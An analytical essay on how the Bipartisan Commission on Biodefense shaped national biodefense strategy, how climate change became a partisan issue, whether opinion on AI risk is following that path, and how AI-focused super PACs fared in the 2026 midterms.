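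Panjabi moved in the opposite direction. He was senior director for global health security and biodefense in Biden's White House until August 2023. He became an ex officio member of the commission that November and a commissioner in February 2026, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). By then he was also a senior partner at Flagship Pioneering, a biotechnology investment firm. He said the commission's work had been "incredibly helpful" to him in the White House. His testimony is useful because he was in a position to know, although he was joining the commission when he gave it.

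The commission probably did not get Monaco or Wainstein their later jobs, because both were already well qualified. But people who leave the commission for government can take its ideas with them, and those who return to it know what happened to those ideas. The best example is Robert Kadlec, the commission's first study director. He had run biodefense policy in Bush's White House, and from 2017 he was President Trump's assistant health secretary for preparedness.

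### How one recommendation became a national strategy

The Blueprint criticized the division of responsibility for biodefense among as many as a dozen departments and more than fifty political appointees. It listed ten presidential directives and nine laws as examples of the instructions they were supposed to follow. Its third recommendation was for the vice president to direct the writing of a single national strategy. Officials would collect the existing policies, work out what the government was spending on each requirement, publish the strategy with an implementation plan, and review it every four years.

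On 28 October 2015, the day the Blueprint came out, Lieberman and Ridge testified about it to the Senate homeland security committee. In December they met Vice President Biden together with the committee's Republican chairman, Ron Johnson, and its senior Democrat, Tom Carper. Johnson called the committee's April 2016 hearing the second on biodefense, after the one with Ridge and Lieberman (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2016). In May the committee passed the National Biodefense Strategy Act, which would have required the president to write and update a strategy.

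That bill reached the Senate calendar but went no further, according to ProPublica's *National Biodefense Strategy Act of 2016*. But the annual defence authorisation act, which Obama signed in December 2016, required four departments to write a strategy together, as GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* explains. Trump's White House published the strategy in September 2018. Kadlec presented it at the University of Texas three weeks later, according to the Strauss Center's *Evolution of Biodefense Policy* (2018).

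The evidence that the panel influenced the Senate bill is strong, because the committee heard the panel's case and then passed a bill that matched its recommendation. The link to the defence act is less direct. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the Blueprint in February 2016, so some members who dealt with defence bills knew the proposal. An opinion article in The Hill, *Congress needs to act now to prevent another biodisaster like anthrax, Zika*, credited the provision to the panel's recommendation.

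Other people wanted a strategy too. GAO, the congressional auditor, had called for a strategic approach to the government's fragmented efforts. Obama's science advisers also proposed measures as part of a national biodefense strategy, in slides that the White House (2016) published in July, though this came after the Blueprint and may have drawn on it. Ebola and Zika had made Congress more attentive. Kadlec might have pushed for a strategy even if he had never worked for the panel. The panel probably hastened the requirement and helped determine its form, but the idea already had support.

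The strategy also left out much of what the panel had wanted. Trump put the health secretary, not the vice president, in charge of implementing it, and the secretary delegated important parts of the work to the office of Kadlec, the commission's former study director. In *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), the commission judged that execution had "stalled" because one department can't tell the others what to do, and that nobody in Kadlec's position could do the job properly.

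In June 2020 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also argued for clearer authority in *Clear Lines of Responsibility Would Facilitate Implementation of the National Biodefense Strategy*. Biden's White House issued a new strategy in 2022, this time with the full implementation plan that the commission had requested the year before. The commission counts both strategies as results of its work.

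### How much the government carried out

In 2015 the panel thought the government could carry out all the panel's recommendations within five years. *Biodefense in Crisis* reported the status of the 87 action items at the end of that period. The government had completed 3, partly acted on 56 and done nothing about 22. It had addressed the remaining 6 through emergency measures against covid-19 that might not last. One of these measures was Trump's decision to put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the pandemic response, which gave Pence no lasting authority over biodefense.

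A completion rate of about 3 per cent is poor, but the record is hard to judge because the large "partial action" category can include both nearly finished reforms and small first steps. The commission itself also graded the government's work, and low grades support its case for continuing.

The panel's early list of successes was more generous, and included 129,462,196 "media impressions" from the press conference that launched the Blueprint. It also listed the 2016 budget's doubling of a federal fund for buying drugs and vaccines against biological threats. Obama sent Congress his budget request for that year in February 2015, months before the Blueprint appeared, so the Blueprint can't have prompted it.

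In *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thanked the White House and Congress for taking up "many of our previous recommendations", but used the subtitle to call for "immediate action". The report had 36 recommendations and 185 action items, more than twice as many action items as in 2015. Two years later, the commission's page at the Atlantic Council still described the United States as unprepared for a biological attack.

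### A subject with few opponents

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that in a poll it helped conduct in early 2016, nearly 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about natural outbreaks and almost nine in ten thought terrorists might use biological weapons. No large constituency in either party stood to lose from a national biodefense strategy. The commission's success with that proposal is therefore weak evidence about whether a similar panel could persuade legislators to accept a carbon fee.

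Specific outbreaks caused party disputes even before covid-19. Congress took about seven months to approve money to combat Zika in 2016, partly because of a fight over Planned Parenthood, the reproductive-health organisation. That December, the panel's *Biodefense Indicators* (2016) criticised a politicised response.

The pandemic made this much harder to avoid. *Biodefense in Crisis* came out ten weeks after Trump left office and had to judge his record without appearing to take a side. It called the federal response "disorganized and contradictory" but praised the speed of vaccine development. It also pointed out that both Obama and Trump had eliminated biodefense posts in the White House and then had to appoint emergency coordinators. It took no position on the origin of the virus and asked for a permanent system to investigate such questions. Commissioners from both parties could sign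 this, but it gave little guidance to a legislator who had to take a position on the origin.

The report made less careful claims about what its own advice could have achieved. It said that adopting the 2015 recommendations would have greatly helped to keep covid-19 from becoming a pandemic, but it also said that nobody will ever know what difference full implementation of the 2018 strategy would have made. The second statement is easier to defend, because even a better-organised American government would have faced a virus that started spreading abroad.

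Expert advisers can also become controversial through their employers. William Karesh, a veterinarian who has been an ex officio member since the panel started in 2014, was then an executive at EcoHealth Alliance. The commission could not have foreseen that EcoHealth's research partnership with a laboratory in Wuhan would become central to the argument over the origin of COVID-19.

Like Henry Paulson on the carbon dividend plan, Republican commissioners Ridge and Upton may also have trouble reassuring Trump's supporters that a proposal is safe for Republicans. Ridge publicly supported Biden in 2020, and Upton voted to impeach Trump in 2021. Their records matter less when the commission is explaining a technical gap to a committee chairman than when the subject has become a test of party loyalty.

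### Established people and newcomers

Kadlec, Monaco, Wainstein and Panjabi had all held senior White House posts before they joined the commission. Panjabi, whom Shalala called "one of our next generation leaders" when he became a commissioner, had already run the White House office responsible for biodefense. The commission let all four keep working on the subject with colleagues from the other party while they were out of office.

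The commission has trained a few of its own staff. Robert Bradley and John O'Brien were associates in 2021 and associate directors by 2026. Patricia de la Sota rose from staff assistant to operations manager. But with only four or five staff at a time, it can't produce many experts this way.

The commission also does some teaching. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says it gave congressional staff an hour-long introduction to the main pandemic preparedness law in May 2023, at the request of a bipartisan caucus. The Ford School of Public Policy's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026) reports that the commission spent a day at the University of Michigan in April 2026. In June 2026 it held a public meeting on AI and biological threats, *Pandora's prompt* (2026). A young specialist could learn from any of these events and perhaps meet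 a former cabinet secretary, but would still need to find a job elsewhere.

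## How climate change became a party issue, and whether AI is following

Climate change, like biodefense, was once not clearly associated with either party. In 1997, 47 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had "already begun to happen", according to Dunlap's *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008). By March 2026, the figures were 28 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Supporters of the two parties still hold fairly similar views on AI, and people who work on AI policy would like to keep it that way.

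### Thirty years of Gallup polls

Gallup asks when the effects of global warming will begin, with answers ranging from already to never. Since 2001 it has also asked whether the past century's warming is "due more to the effects of pollution from human activities" or to "natural changes in the environment". The table's figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and those for 2026 come from Gallup.

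| Per cent agreeing | Effects have begun: Republicans | Effects have begun: Democrats | Gap | Mainly human cause: Republicans | Mainly human cause: Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48 | 52 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 49 | 61 | 12 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| 2008 | 42 | 76 | 34 | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| 2010 | 29 | 70 | 41 | 31 | 68 | 37 |
| 2016 | 41 | 75 | 34 | 43 | 84 | 41 |
| 2026 | 28 | 82 | 54 | 28 | 90 | 62 |

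Published figures for the same year can differ by a few points, as the two versions of 1997 do, and Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people each time, but these problems matter little when the gap is 54 points.

On the first question, the Democratic figure rose by 30 points between 1997 and 2026, while the Republican figure fell by 20. Democrats moved toward the scientific consensus and Republicans moved away from it, but Republican doubt alone explains less than half of the gap.

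Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey by Muhlenberg College (2025), 52 per cent of Republicans said there was solid evidence that the planet was warming. Some Republicans apparently accept that temperatures are rising but not that the effects have begun.

The division was wider among college graduates. Between 2009 and 2016, 64 per cent of Democrats without a college degree said the effects of climate change had begun, against 35 per cent of Republicans without one. Among graduates, the figures were 81 and 36 per cent. Graduates fill most policy jobs, so the parties' potential experts were probably further apart than their voters overall.

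### From Kyoto to the Tea Party

The first party dispute over climate change was about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which richer countries agreed to cut their emissions. President Clinton's administration negotiated it, and Vice President Al Gore was its best-known American supporter. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina at the time of the treaty, who dismissed climate change without looking into the science. He said all he knew was that "Al Gore was for it, and therefore I was against it". Most Republican voters were slower to take sides. In 2002 the gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the effects of climate change had begun was still only ten points.

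The gap grew during George W. Bush's presidency. In Gallup's annual March polls, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 52 per cent in 2003 to 44 per cent in 2006, two months before Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached cinemas. The share who thought the effects had begun was 45 per cent just before the film, 46 per cent a year later and 42 per cent the year after that. These dates don't fit the common view that the film drove Republicans away.

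Opponents of climate policy were also well organised. Dunlap and colleagues describe a network of fossil-fuel companies, business groups, conservative think tanks and sympathetic media that feared regulation and disputed the science to prevent it. After Barack Obama's election in 2008, Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, which made a law limiting emissions a real possibility. The Tea Party, a protest movement against Obama's policies, grew rapidly in 2009, and Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks directed much of the movement's anger at the climate bill. These two groups later lobbied for the First Step Act, so they were opposed to this policy, not to working with the left.

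Between March 2008 and March 2010, the share of Republicans who said the effects of global warming had begun fell from 42 to 29 per cent. Both presidential candidates in 2008 had accepted that human activity was warming the planet. Before the election, Science News' *(Political) party animals* had reported that the researchers Dunlap and McCright thought a victory for John McCain, the Republican, might offer the best chance of winning over sceptics. The magazine added that Republicans might harden their opposition if Obama won and used the science to justify costly policies.

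According to Common Dreams' *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), the share of all Americans who told the Pew Research Center that humans were causing global warming fell from 47 to 36 per cent in the 18 months to October 2009. Party politics can't explain the whole drop, because Democrats became more doubtful too. The country was in a deep recession, and people had more immediate worries.

The Republican drop also reversed for a time. By 2016, 41 per cent of Republicans said the effects of climate change had begun, close to the share before Obama's election. That share fell again during the Trump years. In 2026 only 6 per cent of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

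### Who voters heard from

A party cue is a signal from party leaders or media that tells supporters which position belongs to their side. People can also take cues from leaders they dislike, by rejecting the positions those leaders hold. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans responded to Democrats this way on climate. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to track politicians' messages in the news. Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in climate coverage.

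*How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by Merkley and Stecula, gives more detail. At times Democrats appeared in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90 per cent of their messages supported climate science or action. Republicans appeared less and less often after 2001, eventually in under a tenth of stories. Fewer than 20 per cent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science while Bush was president, though over 40 per cent opposed climate science or policy in Obama's second term. Republicans who followed the news in the 2000s therefore heard a clear message from Democrats but little from their own party, whose messages were mixed.

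The order of events could be misleading, because a major climate bill puts Democrats in the news and gives Republicans something to oppose at the same time. So Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans became more sceptical of climate science after seeing Democratic politicians endorse it. This is better evidence of cause than the order of events, although the experiment measured only immediate reactions.

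In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) also found that politicians' rhetoric mattered. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change but no more likely to reject evolution, so general distrust of science can't explain the pattern.

Merkley and Stecula think that organised denial had little direct effect on the public. People and groups who denied the science appeared in no more than a quarter of climate articles between 1984 and 2014, and less often as time passed. But they concede that organised opponents may have influenced Republican politicians, who could have given their voters a different cue. This makes the two explanations easier to reconcile than Merkley and Stecula suggest. Pressure from these opponents may have kept Republican leaders quiet or hostile, which left Democrats as the main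 voices for action.

Van Boven and colleagues tested how party endorsement affects support for a policy. In 2014 they described a carbon policy to about 1,000 people. Some read about a cap on emissions with tradable permits, an idea associated with Democrats. Others read about a carbon tax that would pay for cuts in other taxes, which some prominent conservatives preferred. The researchers also randomly varied which party in the House had supposedly proposed the policy and which opposed it. Respondents then rated their support from −3 to +3.

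| Average support | Democrats proposed it | Republicans proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic respondents | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Republican respondents | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gap | 1.52 | 0.18 |

The gap almost disappeared when Republicans were the sponsors, and the label had a similar effect on both policies. This helps explain why having Republican authors did not save the carbon dividend plan after the party's leaders rejected it.

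In the experiment, one party always supported the policy while the other opposed it, so the results can't show what happens when both parties sponsor a bill, which matters for coalition-building. They also can't show how much people were following their own party and how much they were reacting against the other.

Respondents also overestimated how partisan other people were. They guessed that Republicans would rate a Democratic proposal at −0.82 on average, but the actual average was close to zero. A Republican legislator who makes the same mistake will think his voters are more hostile to Democratic proposals than they are. However, the few who vote in primaries may be hostile enough to end his career, as Inglis found in 2010.

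### Whether advocates could have prevented it

Gore was a poor messenger to Republicans, about 75 per cent of whom viewed him unfavourably around the time of his film. In 2007 he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News. Merkley and Stecula advise advocates to work with respected conservatives and to keep scientific questions out of party politics where they can.

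That advice is sound but would have been hard to follow. Nobody appointed Gore as a spokesman, and environmental groups could not have stopped a former vice president from making a film. They did look for conservative messengers, as in the failed evangelical campaign. Advocates also needed attention to get a bill through Congress, and a bill to limit emissions was bound to involve politicians.

Better wording would probably not have saved them. Dunlap and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies of climate messages and found that any effects were usually modest. Only one study tested favourable messages alongside a message denying climate change, as people would encounter them in real life. The denial message reduced belief in climate change, and the favourable ones had no effect.

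Advocates' choices therefore probably had more effect on how fast and how far the parties divided than on whether they divided at all. The strongest criticism is that the best-known advocates came from one party while the other party's leaders said little. If the movement had recruited more Republicans before 2009, some might have been willing to speak up when the Tea Party arrived, though they would have needed political protection as well as arguments.

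### Opinion on AI

Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in June 2025. Two years earlier, the figures were 59 per cent for Republicans and 46 per cent for Democrats. If Republican concern keeps falling and Democratic concern keeps rising, Democrats will become clearly more concerned than Republicans.

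In autumn 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Comparing this with the Pew result doesn't show that a gap has opened, because the polls asked different questions, and somebody can worry about AI in daily life and still think its pace is about right.

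In the AP-NORC poll, most supporters of each party wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling it.

In another poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults about extinction for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026 and grouped them by their 2024 vote, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports. These figures combine or repeat its published results.

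| Per cent | Right | Left | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| The risk is at least significant | 34 | 43 | 9 |
| The risk is at least moderate | 61 | 72 | 11 |
| AI development should pause | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| AI development should continue unabated | 40 | 28 | 12 |

Agreement was slightly closer on the danger than on slowing down. Even on the right, slightly more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue unabated. The poll was conducted online and asked about a risk that had dominated the week's news, so it may exaggerate how firmly people hold these views.

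### The president's cue

On 14 September, while Public First was still polling, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026) reports that in further posts he called AI risk a "HOAX" and blamed it on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Anthropic's chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Many respondents had probably answered before they heard about the posts, so the poll is more useful as a baseline than as evidence that Trump failed to persuade his voters.

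Congressional Republicans, the Pentagon and executives of the defence-software company Palantir amplified his message, arguing mainly that America must beat China. According to Nicastro, they also began to blame concern about AI on effective altruism, a movement based largely in the San Francisco Bay Area that tries to work out how to do the most good. This gives Republicans a reason to distrust people worried about AI before considering their argument, much as Gore's association with the issue did on climate change.

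Other conservatives sent the opposite signal. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, appeared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at an event in Washington that week. Nicastro criticised the White House in *The American Conservative*, a conservative magazine. The Blaze, another conservative outlet, wrote that both sides shared the fear of AI and noted that several technology executives wanted to pace its development.

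A president has a much larger audience than any of them. But a Republican voter who hears Bannon disagree with Trump learns that loyal members of his side hold both views. By the late 2000s, Republicans had become too scarce in climate news to give voters much of that reassurance.

### How AI differs from climate

Democratic leaders are less united on AI than they were on climate. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, then signed a milder one the next year. In September 2026, Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If nearly every prominent Democrat came to support strict limits while Trump's view prevailed among Republicans, voters would get clear, opposing cues from the two parties, as they did on climate.

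People can also see some of AI's effects for themselves. In 1997 only a quarter of Americans expected global warming to threaten their way of life within their lifetimes. By contrast, a truck driver in rural Minnesota told the Associated Press he could already picture self-driving lorries taking his job. A teacher in Utah worried about what AI was doing to children, and neither concern is limited to one party.

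Personal experience may not be enough to keep the parties in agreement, though. Dunlap and colleagues found that studies of people who had lived through droughts, floods or rising temperatures showed small, mixed or no effects on their views of climate change. Strong partisans reacted least in some of these studies. People who worry about jobs or children also may not support testing AI models for catastrophic risks.

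Rivalry with China makes cross-party agreement on AI harder. It helped ClearPath argue for clean technology, but in AI it is an argument against slowing down, and Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competition with China highly important. Some safety measures, such as protecting powerful models from theft, can still appeal to people who want to win that competition, but a pause is much harder to reconcile with that goal.

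### Signs of a lasting divide

The clearest sign that AI is becoming a party issue would be a growing gap between the parties on a question that pollsters repeat in the same words for several years. For a rough comparison, the party gap on whether the effects of climate change had begun grew from 12 points in 2001 to 34 in 2008. Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI is well suited to tracking this because it has been asked since 2021. A gap of more than 20 points in either direction that lasted through several surveys would be hard to explain as chance or a reaction to the week's news.

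Trust in government is a less reliable measure. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, but they may have been judging the Trump administration. If the gap reverses under a Democratic president, the question is measuring views of the president more than views of AI.

Politicians' speeches might provide an earlier warning. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) used software to sort climate change speeches given in Congress between 1996 and 2015 and compare the parties' themes. The same method could show whether Republicans and Democrats have started to describe AI as two different problems. Researchers could also repeat the experiment by Van Boven and colleagues with a bill on AI testing. If support barely changes with the sponsor's party, most voters have not yet learned which side is supposed to favour the bill.

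Pollsters should also compare graduates' views on AI risk with everyone else's. Education raised belief in climate change much more among Democrats than among Republicans. If the same pattern appears on AI, the people most qualified for policy jobs will be among the most divided, and it will start to be possible to tell which party would hire an expert from their view of the risk.

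## What Republicans paid for supporting climate action

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, once opposed climate action because Al Gore supported it, but later changed his mind. He lost the Republican primary in June 2010, and other Republicans took his defeat as a warning. If he lost because he supported climate action, Republicans have reason to keep quiet about AI risk too. But Inglis had also broken with his party on several other issues, and some Republicans who took similar positions on climate kept their seats.

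### Inglis's change of mind

Inglis served in the House from 1993 to 1999, left to honour a term-limits pledge, and won his old seat back in 2004. That year his eldest son, who was about to vote for the first time, told him to do better on the environment. On a trip to Antarctica with the House Science Committee, he saw ice-core records of past carbon dioxide levels, which convinced him of the climate science. Later, at the Great Barrier Reef, he met an Australian scientist who shared his Christian faith and whose example made him want to act.

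In May 2009 Bob Inglis introduced the Raise Wages, Cut Carbon Act. It would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton, rising to $100 over three decades, and used the money to cut payroll taxes. Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, and Dan Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, cosponsored it. A month later, as OnTheIssues' *Bob Inglis on Energy & Oil* records, Inglis voted against the Democrats' bill to cap emissions. He sided with his party on that bill, which, unlike his own, had a chance of passing.

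Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina came second in a five-way Republican primary on 8 June 2010, and two weeks later Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, beat him in the runoff by 71 per cent to 29, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*.

### Climate and the bank rescue

Inglis gave more than one explanation for his defeat. That November he called his belief in climate change his "most enduring heresy". The Christian Science Monitor reports that he also blamed his refusal to indulge conspiracy theories about President Obama.

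Other accounts put more weight on Bob Inglis's vote for the 2008 bank rescue. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* called that vote his "biggest sin", then listed his opposition to the troop surge in Iraq, his support for climate legislation and his vote to reprimand Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican who had shouted "You lie!" at Obama. The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, celebrated his defeat in *Good-Bye, 'Bailout Bob' Inglis*. Fox News' *S.C. Congressman Bob Inglis Ousted in GOP Runoff* reported that he had also annoyed activists by telling them to turn off the commentator Glenn Beck.

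Three months before the vote, Roll Call's *S.C. Lawmaker Faces Crowded GOP Primary* (2010) listed Inglis's support for reducing carbon emissions among the positions that irked hard-core conservatives, so climate was not just an explanation people found afterwards. But in 2008 he had easily beaten a primary challenger who thought his views on the environment and Iraq made him vulnerable. That challenger raised less than $30,000, whereas Gowdy expected to have raised almost $400,000 by the end of March 2010.

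Other Republicans' results help to separate the effect of Inglis's position on climate from that of his vote for the bank rescue. Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina congressman, had voted for the rescue but not for the climate bill. On the night Inglis lost, Barrett lost the runoff for governor by 65 per cent to 35. Voting for the rescue was therefore probably a political risk in South Carolina even for someone with conventional views on climate. But of the 91 House Republicans who voted for it, only Inglis lost a primary for his House seat in 2010.

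Flake, the more revealing comparison, backed the same carbon tax as Inglis but voted against the bank rescue. Arizona Republicans nominated him for the Senate in 2012, and he won. The comparison is imperfect because he never became known for climate policy as Inglis did. Still, it suggests that supporting a carbon tax alone did not necessarily end a Republican's career. Inglis had given conservatives several reasons to distrust him by the time the Tea Party was looking for incumbents to remove.

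In 2012 Inglis founded the organisation now called republicEn at George Mason University. It recruits conservatives who support action on climate change. The John F. Kennedy Library Foundation gave him its Profile in Courage Award in 2015. His defeat brought him a national audience, but an award associated with a Democratic president probably did not impress the voters who had rejected him.

### Republicans who lost to Democrats

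Carlos Curbelo also supported a carbon tax and lost his seat, but in a general election rather than a Republican primary. He represented the southern tip of Florida, where rising seas were a local problem and Hillary Clinton won by 16 points in 2016. That year he and Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus, which admitted members in pairs, one from each party.

Curbelo introduced his carbon-tax bill in July 2018 and won the Republican primary easily the following month. In November he lost to the Democrat Debbie Mucarsel-Powell by less than two points, as Democrats gained about 40 House seats. Fellow caucus members Mia Love of Utah and John Faso of New York also lost to Democrats that day.

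An earlier resolution calling for action on climate change gives a slightly larger sample. Seventeen House Republicans introduced it in March 2017. By the end of 2018, seven of them had won re-election, five had resigned or retired, and four, including Curbelo, had lost to Democrats. Only Mark Sanford of South Carolina had lost a Republican primary, and he had become better known for criticising Trump than for his views on climate.

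Most of the eight Republicans who voted for the 2009 climate bill also stayed in Congress. Five won re-election to the House in 2010, and Mark Kirk of Illinois won a Senate seat after promising to oppose the bill as a senator. John McHugh left to become Obama's Army secretary, and Mike Castle lost the Senate primary in Delaware to a Tea Party candidate.

These groups are small, and their members were not typical Republicans. Many represented swing districts, where primary voters may have forgiven a moderate who could win in November. Republicans who expected voters to punish them could avoid supporting climate action, so counting defeats misses most of the effect of fear. Kirk's retreat is one sign of that fear. The political scientists Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong argue in *Rejecting Compromise* (2020) that legislators turn down deals that would advance their own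 goals because they fear primary voters. Well-known defeats like Inglis's could sustain that fear even if they were rare.

Swing districts also made the caucus fragile. The Republicans most willing to work with Democrats on climate often held the seats that Democrats most wanted to win. A good election for Democrats could therefore unseat their Republican partners even if no Republican voter objected to climate action.

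### How John Curtis kept his party's trust

John Curtis of Utah founded the Conservative Climate Caucus in 2021, and Utah elected him to the Senate in 2024. In the Republican primary he won about 49 per cent of the vote against three opponents, including Trent Staggs, whom Trump had endorsed. His election shows that supporting climate action does not always end a Republican's career.

Joining his caucus required much less of Republicans than supporting Inglis's bill. The caucus admitted only Republicans and did not require them to support a tax or any particular bill. In its principles, it accepted that industry had contributed to climate change, but also said that fossil fuels could be part of the solution and stressed China's emissions. As with ClearPath's platform, members could sign on without saying the party had been wrong. About 80 House Republicans eventually joined, compared with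 the 43 in the Climate Solutions Caucus in July 2018.

Utah's election rules also helped Curtis. Staggs won the party's convention, but Utah lets candidates reach the primary by collecting signatures, so a few thousand committed delegates could not end Curtis's campaign. In 2026, Representative Blake Moore likewise lost the convention to Karianne Lisonbee and then beat her in the primary, according to KUER's *Moore and Maloy fend off conservative challengers in the Utah GOP primaries* (2026). Inglis could not rely on primary voters to overrule party activists, because both groups wanted him out.

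An environmentalist could object that Curtis stayed in office because he asked for so little on climate. He voted against the Democrats' 2022 climate law. In April 2025 he and three other Republican senators urged their leader not to repeal the law's energy tax credits all at once, but that July he voted for the budget law that ended many of them. Unlike Inglis and Curbelo, though, he was still in Congress to argue about the details. His career suggests that Republicans could accept climate science and promote cleaner technology with little political damage. It is weaker evidence of how he would have fared if he had campaigned for a carbon tax.

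### Donors, aides and scholars

Donors could punish Republicans without defeating them in elections. Americans for Prosperity asked politicians to sign a pledge to oppose climate legislation that increased government revenue, and more than 400 officeholders had signed by 2013. A signatory who later supported a carbon tax that increased revenue would have broken a written promise. But many signatories probably opposed such taxes anyway, so the number of signatories doesn't measure how many the pledge deterred.

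For staff and think-tank scholars, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Jerry Taylor spent more than two decades at the libertarian Cato Institute, where he argued against climate policy. After changing his mind, he left in 2014 and founded the Niskanen Center, which supported a carbon tax. His move could be seen as the loss of a post or as a promotion to running an institution.

There seems to be no study that follows Republican aides who worked on climate and compares their careers with those of similar colleagues. Such a study would be difficult because aides change jobs for many reasons, and offices that reject applicants for their views rarely say so. ClearPath's former staff have done well in Republican offices and at the Energy Department, but they promoted policies that the party could accept, so their careers provide little evidence about what happens to an aide who openly supports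 a carbon tax.

### AI and the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first in which large sums went to candidates because of their positions on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, had founded Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger AI safeguards, according to *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026). Its main rival, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Each network used separate groups to support Republicans and Democrats.

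Three days after the election, Gage wrote in *The AI factions* (2026) that most of the Republicans Public First had backed had lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) uses federal filings to give a fuller list of the candidates the network's Republican arm had supported by 1 December, and four of those eight won.

| Republican candidate | Seat | Spending in support | Result |
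|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas 35th district | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah 3rd district | $1.00 million | Won |
| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd district | $0.96 million | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer | Texas 9th district | $0.90 million | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Florida 25th district | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma, Senate | $0.81 million | Won |
| John Cowan | Georgia 11th district | $0.76 million | Won (projected) |
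| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $0.26 million | Won |

About 60 per cent of this money went to the four losers. The winners mostly ran in places where Republicans usually win. Maloy won by 58 per cent to 35 on early returns in a district that KSL's *Celeste Maloy wins election in 3rd District, AP projects* described as heavily conservative. Hern took roughly 60 per cent in Oklahoma, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Election Results*. UA.News' *John Cowan projected to win Georgia election* reported that Trump had carried Cowan's district by about 23 points in 2024, but Cowan led by less than eight when forecasters projected his victory.

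Public First can't claim much credit for Ricketts either. Fairshake, a group funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent about $14.1 million supporting him, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). That was more than 50 times what Public First's Republican arm spent.

Republicans' midterm losses do not show that voters punished them for supporting AI safeguards. Democrats gained 43 seats in the House and seven in the Senate, according to OU Daily's *Platforms, priorities of Oklahoma's newly elected officials* (2026). But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

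The results on the other side of the AI dispute support this reading. Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races, and Gage reports that all three lost. One was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. If support for AI safeguards was what hurt Republicans, those with industry money should have done better.

The networks' overall records mainly reflect which seats they chose. Public First says 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, while Leading the Future won 41 of 48 after spending widely in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First put its spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future put its own at $54 million or more. Independent trackers report lower spending, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost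 in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a total of $79 million for all AI groups.

Primaries are a better test of whether a party punishes its own members. After New York's June primary, an article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that every candidate Public First had supported had won except Alex Bores, a Democrat. Maloy, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, beat a challenger from her right that month. But Trump had also endorsed her, and political groups like to back candidates who are already likely to win.

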